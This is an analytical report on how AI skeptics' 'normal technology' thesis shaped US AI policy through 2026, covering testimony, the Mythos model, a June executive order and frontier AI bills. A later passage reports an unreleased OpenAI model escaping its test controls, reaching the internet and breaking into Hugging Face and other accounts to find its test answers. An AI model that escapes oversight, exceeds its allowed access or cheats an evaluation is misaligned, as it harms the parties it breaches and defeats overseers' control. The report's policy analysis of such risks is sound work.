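A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification. Narayanan and Kapoor consider export controls on chips modest, and they think voluntary tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their position is therefore less absolute than their slogan. If a restriction delays a dangerous ability by six months, and hospitals spend those months repairing their software, the restriction has helped build resilience.

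"AI as Normal Technology" also rejects the idea of a single AI arms race. It argues that races break out in particular industries and that rules for those industries should deal with them. If a self-driving car kills someone, people can usually tell which company made it, so the company has a reason to be careful. The harm done by social media is harder to trace, and its companies have had less reason to change. The essay observes that the US and China have mostly competed over building models, and that neither has rushed to use AI recklessly. In his lecture, Narayanan told policymakers to promote diffusion rather than innovation. On that view, a country gains little from inventing the best model if it barely uses it.

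"AI as Normal Technology" sets aside military AI. This is a large omission, because a race would be most literal between armed forces, and their work is the hardest for the public to see.

### Who used the phrase

Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, a former chief of staff at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, did the most to bring the argument to Congress. He first used it in a talk that FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, published on May 31, 2025. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) credits both scholars and applies their idea to cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about two thirds of the market. It suggests familiar remedies, such as requiring the three companies to treat customers equally or, if necessary, breaking up their businesses.

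Four days later Ramzanali told a House subcommittee the same thing at greater length. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (2025) includes a section headed "AI is a Normal Technology that Needs Normal Regulation". He reminded members that six railroad companies controlled 90% of the anthracite coal market by 1900, and that in 1906 Congress made railroads sell their coal holdings. He wanted officials to enforce existing laws against AI companies and Congress to fill the gaps. He also opposed the ban on state AI laws that the House had just passed.

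Ramzanali used "normal" to argue that the government should regulate AI companies as firmly as railroads, though a listener might expect the word to mean that it should leave AI alone. His testimony passes the tests of timing, wording and credit, since he named the authors seven weeks after their essay came out. But he was only a witness, and although the Senate removed the ban four weeks later, it did so mostly for other reasons.

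The other uses are better evidence of how far the phrase spread than of what it changed. The World Bank lecture gave Narayanan an audience at an institution that advises many governments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, a report for policymakers, examines global security through two main lenses, "normal technology" and "autonomous power". Paul Ohm, a legal scholar who reviewed the essay in Jotwell in June 2026, thinks it puts the burden of proof on people who say AI is unlike anything before it. He also praises the phrase because it "can contain multitudes". In his view, scholars who study racial bias in AI and state legislators who oppose preemption can both gather under it and gain strength in numbers, even though many of them might disagree with important parts of the essay.

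Officials could also have reached the conclusion on their own. Senators were speaking of AI as an ordinary tool in early May 2025, within weeks of the essay's publication. Some may have read it, but people had been comparing AI with electricity and the internet for years, and in 2024 the French AI Commission had predicted gradual change. An official crediting Narayanan and Kapoor with changing a decision would be much better evidence of their influence than senators using similar language.

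### What Washington did with the advice

The federal government acted on some of the essay's recommendations and went against others.

| Advice | What the federal government did |
|---|---|
| Don't restrict who may hold the technology | Rejected licences and supported open-weight models, but kept export controls on chips |
| Promote adoption, AI literacy and worker training | Told agencies to adopt AI faster, promoted AI in schools and planned to retrain workers |
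| Reduce uncertainty through research and monitoring | Kept testing frontier models, but cancelled research grants, including some on deepfakes |
| Strengthen defences outside the models | Planned to enforce DNA screening, but dropped cybersecurity duties for telephone carriers |
| Protect democratic institutions and the information people rely on | Told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its AI guidance |
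| Require transparency and audits, and protect independent researchers | Had taken no concrete action by May 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapoor |

The dates don't support crediting the essay with the first two rows. OMB told agencies to speed up their use of AI on April 3, 2025, twelve days before the essay came out. Dean Ball had largely drafted the AI Action Plan by the end of April. Industry and the Republican Party wanted light rules anyway.

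The cybersecurity decision is the clearest case of the government doing the opposite of what the essay recommends. Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into at least eight American carriers and could intercept the calls of presidential candidates. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission responded by requiring carriers to secure their networks. It reversed that requirement in November 2025 and relied on the carriers' voluntary promises, according to *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026). The essay calls for resilience in place of restrictions on models, so a government following it would have done more to secure telephone networks.

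Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience is neglected because it needs Congress to spend money and many agencies to cooperate, while a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. This explains why a government might prefer extraordinary measures to resilience, but not why the federal government did little of either in 2025. The simpler reason is that leaving companies alone cost little and was popular with them, while protecting hospitals and telephone networks was expensive and not popular with them.

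People could also reach the same policy from the opposite premise. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, calls the essay's view of AI "deeply wrong" but says its policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. A White House that thought AI was the most important weapon in history could have refused to license models for the same reason.

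The scholars' recommendations on transparency don't depend on their thesis either. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI research automates itself and superintelligence soon follows. In November 2025, the scholars and the *AI 2027* team published a joint text in Asterisk. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* supports independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. It also says that AI must not control critical systems, and that governments should watch for rapid progress that companies keep secret. This agreement was useful to legislators because they could act without deciding which side was right about the future. But California had already enacted transparency and whistleblower rules in September, so the joint text cannot have caused them.

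### Too normal, or not normal enough?

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users. Hospitals may take decades to trust a new sepsis program, but their doctors can open ChatGPT on their phones. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions, and argues that AI is abnormal because it is general and humanlike enough to fit into almost any job without an institution's permission.

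Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures conflate having a tool with depending on it. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2024, one percentage point more than the year before. They add that almost a year after OpenAI put its "thinking" models into ChatGPT, less than 1% of users tried them on any given day. The two surveys of doctors evidently measured different things, so neither settles how quickly medicine is changing.

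The AI Futures Project has a better argument about AI companies themselves. These companies know how to use AI in their own research and need no regulator's approval to do so. If AI made that research much faster, models could become far more capable while hospitals were still testing old ones. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that external obstacles, such as the need to learn from the real world, would prevent a jump to superintelligence. It also acknowledges that its whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

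The AI Futures Project's writers also object to treating loss of control as a "speculative" risk that needs more research first. They point out that in early March 2020, cautious people said nobody had shown that the new coronavirus would spread as fast outside China as in Wuhan. Waiting for that proof was a mistake. Resilience is a partial answer to this objection, because a stock of masks is useful whatever the odds of a pandemic. It is a weaker answer if an AI system can defeat the defences. The project compares relying on ordinary cybersecurity in that case to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency.

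The journalist Derek Thompson accepted half of the thesis. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) thought the economy suggested that AI was normal. But he expected dangerous abilities to appear that even developers had not foreseen, and thought this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. The scholars responded to him in the May 2026 essay, where they called his proposals vague and asked where he would draw the line.

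The technology critic Audrey Watters objected in a November 2026 talk that calling AI "normal" makes it seem inevitable, as if people had already agreed to it. Narayanan and Kapoor had partly answered this in September 2025. They wrote that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and mentioned two surprises: people's attachment to AI companions and the delusions that flattering chatbots can encourage. They also said they had rejected technological determinism, the idea that a technology dictates what happens to society. They would have preferred the title "AI as Technology", but thought it would not convey that they were offering an alternative to the talk of superintelligence.

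Their reply only partly answers her point. In the same piece they agree with AI's boosters that it "is not going away", and they advise governments to help it spread. Their belief that institutions can choose supports a school that wants to refuse AI altogether, but their recommendations offer it little support. Ohm makes the related complaint that they rely too heavily on resilience and give too little attention to the few companies AI is making more powerful.

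### The thesis in 2026

The economy has behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Thompson noted in May 2026 that growth was average and unemployment was below 5%, and that employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. In the third quarter, American output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year before, at the low end of its range over the past two years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But this is only weak evidence for their view over their opponents', because *AI 2027* also predicted that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people do.

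The essay's prediction about forecasting is easier to test. It said AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting events such as elections, because much of the remaining error comes from chance. Ben Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie on questions from May to August 2026. The prediction still holds, but barely, as the professionals' lead has shrunk from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26. In September, AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest.

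Narayanan and Kapoor's joint text with the *AI 2027* team predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. That prediction has already failed, at least in mathematics. According to Retraction Watch, in October 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that most of the problems had needed only a single prompt. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that mathematics lacks the obstacles they described, because a computer can check a proof and nobody has to test it on patients or in traffic. That is reasonable, but it limits their argument to fields where experiments are slow and mistakes have serious consequences.

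AI research may not be one of those fields. In May 2026 Narayanan, Kapoor and three colleagues reported mounting evidence that AI agents could work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help. They were writing in the newsletter that continues the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In November the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, mainly because it estimated that AI was already speeding up one company's research. This forecast comes from the thesis's leading opponents and doesn't refute it, but if they are right, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor treated as least important for policy will be changing fastest.

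The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to reconcile with the claim that risks arise at deployment. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, with some safeguards deliberately reduced, when the model got past the company's controls, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to its test. According to Ramzanali, it also breached at least four accounts elsewhere. Because no customer had adopted the model, no hospital, regulator or insurer had a chance to intervene.

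The incident is less damaging to the scholars' argument about control. OpenAI could have taken ordinary precautions, such as cutting the test computers off from the internet or watching them more closely. But it failed to, even though it is one of the most experienced companies in the world. Control may be technically easy, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, and still fail because a company is careless or in a hurry.

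Ramzanali returned to Congress on July 30 to testify before a Senate subcommittee. He again drew lessons from the history of regulated industries, but he mentioned neither the essay nor its authors. He asked for mandatory government tests before release and for a requirement that developers address the risks those tests found, provided that the rules did not ban open-weight models. His proposal is not very extraordinary by the scholars' own three criteria, because Congress would pass it in the normal way, it would follow a real break-in, and OpenAI was responsible for the model that did it. But it would give the government a continuing say over which models companies can release, which Narayanan and Kapoor had warned against ten weeks earlier.

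## Did skeptics lose influence when Washington turned to frontier risks in 2026?

In 2026 the skeptics lost much of their influence over what Washington discussed, but the White House still rejected licences for AI models, as Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor had advised. The best evidence of who influenced that decision comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, after officials had spent weeks considering a compulsory review. The order invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Journalists credited an investor, several technology executives and a few officials with delaying or weakening it, but named no academic skeptic.

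### Mythos changes the subject

Sacks gave up his post as the White House's AI adviser in March. Nandita Bose of Reuters reported that he had reached the annual limit of 130 working days for a special government employee. According to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026), he went on to co-chair, with Kratsios, a council that advises the president on science and technology, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

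On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It withheld the model from the public but gave access to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations so they could look for weaknesses in their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).

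Some skeptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. LeCun wrote on X that "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX's *Mythos drama*. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, cited a test in which eight existing models all found a flaw that Anthropic had credited Mythos with discovering. If such tests are a fair comparison, releasing Mythos adds little risk. But spotting a flaw that someone has already found is easier than finding it first, and turning it into a working attack is harder still.

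Bruce Schneier, a security researcher whom Newport quoted, agreed that nobody needed Mythos to find those flaws, but he still wanted more oversight. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), he asked for independent audits, mandatory disclosure of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

The administration took the danger more seriously than LeCun did. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called an urgent meeting with the heads of financial companies. On May 4 the *New York Times* reported that officials were considering mandatory oversight of models before release. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) called this a sharp reversal. Two days later Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said developers might release such models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according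 to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). AI Now had studied the same comparison with medicines, but nothing suggests that Hassett got the idea from AI Now.

The model's abilities persuaded officials after years of warnings had failed to. The officials were not trying to please Anthropic. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* points out that the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" two months earlier.

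Hassett's idea met resistance at once. Politico's *Why AI vetting is freaking people out* reported opposition from free-market think tanks, advisers aligned with the industry and "some academics", whom it did not name. It quoted three experts with different objections:

- Adam Thierer of R Street said that government approval of models could amount to prior restraint, the censorship of speech before publication, which the First Amendment forbids.
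- Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, said laboratory tests can't cover all the uses of a general-purpose technology, so approval would create "a false sense of security".
- Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said many of the worst risks come from models that companies use internally. Barriers to release would only lengthen the time in which outsiders could not examine them.

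Toner is not a skeptic about catastrophic risk, and later events have supported her objection more than the others. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. She preferred to give regulators early access without a veto, which is roughly what the White House chose.

### From 90 days to 30

The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony for an executive order on AI on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before the start. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the abandoned draft, so readers can compare it with the signed text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

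| Question | Plans reported in early May | Draft for May 21 | Order signed on June 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Officials considered requiring it | No | No |
| How long is the government's early access? | Undecided | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Which models? | Possibly all new ones | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | The same |
| Who decides whether a model is above the threshold? | Undecided | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
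| Does it allow compulsory licences? | Hassett compared the process to drug approval | It authorises none | The same |

The signed order lets officials have a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners", such as banks. The draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Both periods end when those partners get the model, not when the public does. Chilson noticed that the order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered or for advising on who should get it next. Either step could delay a release by more than 30 days.

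The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) lists only one other notable change from the draft. The agencies would consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, rather than consulting only the director.

Sacks did the most to stop the May signing. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that he had taken part in a review of the draft that week and that officials thought he supported it. He began to object the night before the ceremony. On Thursday morning he called Trump and "derailed it", a senior White House official told them. Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow innovation and help China, and that a voluntary system might become mandatory.

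The executives' role is less certain. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* named both men along with Sacks, and reported that they had found allies at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. But *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) reported that Musk said he had spoken to Trump only after the president declined to sign, and that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. The industry was also divided, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both indicated that they favoured the voluntary reviews.

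Trump may not have needed much persuasion. *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source who said that the president "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Scheduling was also a problem, because several chief executives could not come at short notice and planned to send subordinates.

### Who won?

Commentators disagreed about who had won. In a post quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier*, Dean Ball, who had left the White House the year before, called the signed order a fairly major win for the people in the administration who worried about safety and a significant loss for Sacks's side. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vice President Vance's counsel, thought Sacks had won on timing but lost the larger fight. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded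 that the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, "still rule the roost".

The disagreement is mostly about what to compare the order with. Ball compared it with Trump's remarks on May 21, after which he had expected a much weaker text or none. CSIS compared it with the licensing that Hassett had suggested two weeks earlier. The second comparison matters more for the skeptics, because they had spent three years arguing against licensing. The government dropped the idea before May 21 and did not revive it in June.

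Sacks has the best claim to credit. According to a source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, Sacks and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's own deputy, had pushed for the clause ruling out compulsory licences, and Sacks had secured the 30-day window, the voluntary framework and a limit to advanced models. But the May draft already had all of these terms except the 30-day figure. If Sacks won the others, he either did so before his telephone call or stopped other officials from removing them afterwards. Companies had asked for 14 days, so 30 looks like a compromise.

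Sacks also described the order as narrower than it is. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), he said it applied only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not to routine updates. The order contains no such limit and lets the NSA set the threshold.

He was hardly an outside expert, since he could still phone the president, and there is no evidence that he took his arguments from Ng. Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) quoted an academic, Serena Booth of Brown University, but she was commenting on the administration's quarrels, not taking part in them.

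The closest link between academics and the order is a proposal that almost nobody mentioned at the time. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, and Ball had proposed a period in which the government could "kick the tires" of a new model. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, noted that the voluntary review in the draft order was similar. Officials may have read the proposal, but CAISI's existing agreements with developers were a simpler source. Ball, however, called the order a mistake that was "teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and he objected that researchers would not know whether a classified threshold covered their own work.

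Thierer and Chilson, who work at free-market institutes, objected to compulsory approval before the draft ruled it out, so the timing is consistent with their having influenced it. But nobody in government credited them, and "licensing" is too common a word to be evidence of their influence. The president disliked regulation, his chief of staff had publicly rebuked Hassett, and much of the industry was opposed. These factors would very probably have been enough to prevent licences even if no skeptic had argued against them.

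The order's longest section has more in common with Narayanan and Kapoor's advice than with Sacks's. It directs agencies to secure their own computers, hire cybersecurity specialists, coordinate the repair of software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor meant by resilience. Their essay came out a year before the order, but the text doesn't use their vocabulary, and any government would have wanted better defences after Mythos. The section provided no new money; the budget office only had to find out whether existing grants could pay for AI that detects flaws.

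### Control without a licence

Skeptics who opposed licences got less predictable government control instead. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that, before the order, the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. No law gave the White House that power, but Anthropic had reason not to anger a government that had already blacklisted it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Ball calling this "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

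The government kept improvising after the order. Later in June, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, reported that another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the models' safeguards. The department acted before agencies could have set up the tests the order called for.

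Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted something like the Commerce Department's directive, but being right gave them no influence over it. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they wrote that policymakers would either invest heavily in resilience or "be forced to take extraordinary actions" that were more burdensome and less effective. The directive has two of the three features they called extraordinary, since it restricted access before anyone had reported harm and without new legislation.

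### A "hoax" and a task force

The hardest weeks for the skeptics came in September. Several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years, and within days executives called for a slowdown. On September 10, Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), arguing that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that larger language models will not be nearly enough. He dismissed the idea that models will design their own successors as a trope from the 1960s. A week later, Ng called the warnings science fiction.

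Other critics were beginning to judge the danger separately from the companies' motives. In *The men building AI want us to fear it. We should*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) suspected the executives of serving themselves but thought dismissing the risk could be catastrophic. Anyone who accepts both points can no longer cite the capture argument as a reason to do nothing.

Trump went further than most skeptics. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Choosing an intelligence chief suggests that he saw advanced AI as a national security issue, even though he dismissed fears of extinction.

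Trump's later remarks were mixed. In early November he told Reuters that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. An innovation-first skeptic could have agreed with most of this, but Trump usually gave China as his reason, as he had in May.

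Academic skeptics were still arguing in public. Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, published an open letter on why AI might not be so dangerous, and the blogger Scott Alexander answered it in October. Both were trying to persuade readers rather than influence legislation. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

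Narayanan did more to adapt his position to the new debate. He was responding to a chart in which Anthropic showed how much of its own work AI now does, and which some readers took as a sign of approaching superintelligence. He gave four reasons to doubt this:

1. Many companies now have AI write almost all their code. They release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers.
2. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse if everyone relies on similar models and has similar ideas.
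3. Once AI can do every task that people are able to specify, they will still have to do the work between tasks, which is hard to define.
4. That human bottleneck is useful, because it gives people chances to check what AI is doing.

The last point led him to propose regulation. Those checks would disappear if AI systems improved themselves in a closed loop, with no people involved. He thought such a loop was a more important and practical target for rules than computing thresholds or definitions of superintelligence. The proposal is a concession to people who fear losing control of AI, because the loop would run inside a company, long before any customer used the result. It also gives legislators something more specific to regulate than "AI as Normal Technology" did.

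### What Congress heard and wrote

Congress kept inviting witnesses who shared some of the skeptics' views, but those witnesses did not tell lawmakers to ignore frontier models. West talked about debt and jobs in June, a week after a House subcommittee scheduled a hearing on frontier models and cybersecurity. Ramzanali asked for compulsory tests in July. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for a ban on state AI laws, said after Trump signed the order that Congress "must address catastrophic risk".

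By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, described in Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | How it compares with skeptics' advice |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Closest to what innovation-first skeptics might accept, apart from the power to block models |
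| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | The licensing that Ng, Narayanan and Kapoor oppose |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Liability fits Bender's request that a company answer for what its system does. Limits on capabilities go far beyond what most skeptics want |

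The proposals also leave stronger state laws in place, which suits the ethics critics and other opponents of preemption. Ball, by contrast, argued in June that a federal law should override state laws because developing frontier models is plainly interstate commerce.

Trahan had said in June that the government could accredit private organisations to work inside AI companies and check their safety practices. Ball, a critic of SB 1047, had proposed in a 2025 paper on private governance that government-authorised private bodies certify developers, so he may have supplied part of the alternative. But accountants and product testers have long worked in a similar way, and Trahan could have taken the idea from them.

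### Defeat, or terms they could accept?

There is a strong case that the skeptics' position collapsed once evidence of danger emerged. In 2024 NTIA could say that it had too little evidence to restrict open models, and in early 2025 Bouverot could say there was no evidence that AI would escape control. Mythos and the July break-in made both claims much harder to defend. LeCun had called the concern over Mythos self-delusion, but the White House, which had strong political reasons to agree with him, spent the spring planning how to inspect such models. By December there were three proposals to let the government block a model, a power Congress had not seriously considered when it published its 2024 roadmap.

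People who fear catastrophe were also now debating how to slow AI down, without the skeptics. On December 1, Lifland (2026) criticised Amodei in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* for rejecting a pause and saying little about international agreements. A year earlier, the public dispute had more often been about whether AI was dangerous enough to slow down at all.

The argument that skeptics kept their influence rests on what the government did. Its main measure was voluntary, covered only hacking, and mostly directed agencies to improve their own defences. The testing framework that followed in August exempted American open models. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted voluntary pre-release testing, Ng had asked for money to study the risks, and Chilson supported CAISI's testing agreements. Skeptics could accept all this without changing their minds about extinction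 risk.

This reading fits the executive branch better, while the change in the skeptics' hold on the agenda in Congress is better described as a collapse. Under either reading, the academics deserve little credit for the result. The ethics critics did worst in the White House, whose order doesn't mention discrimination and classifies the tests that Schneier wanted outsiders to see.
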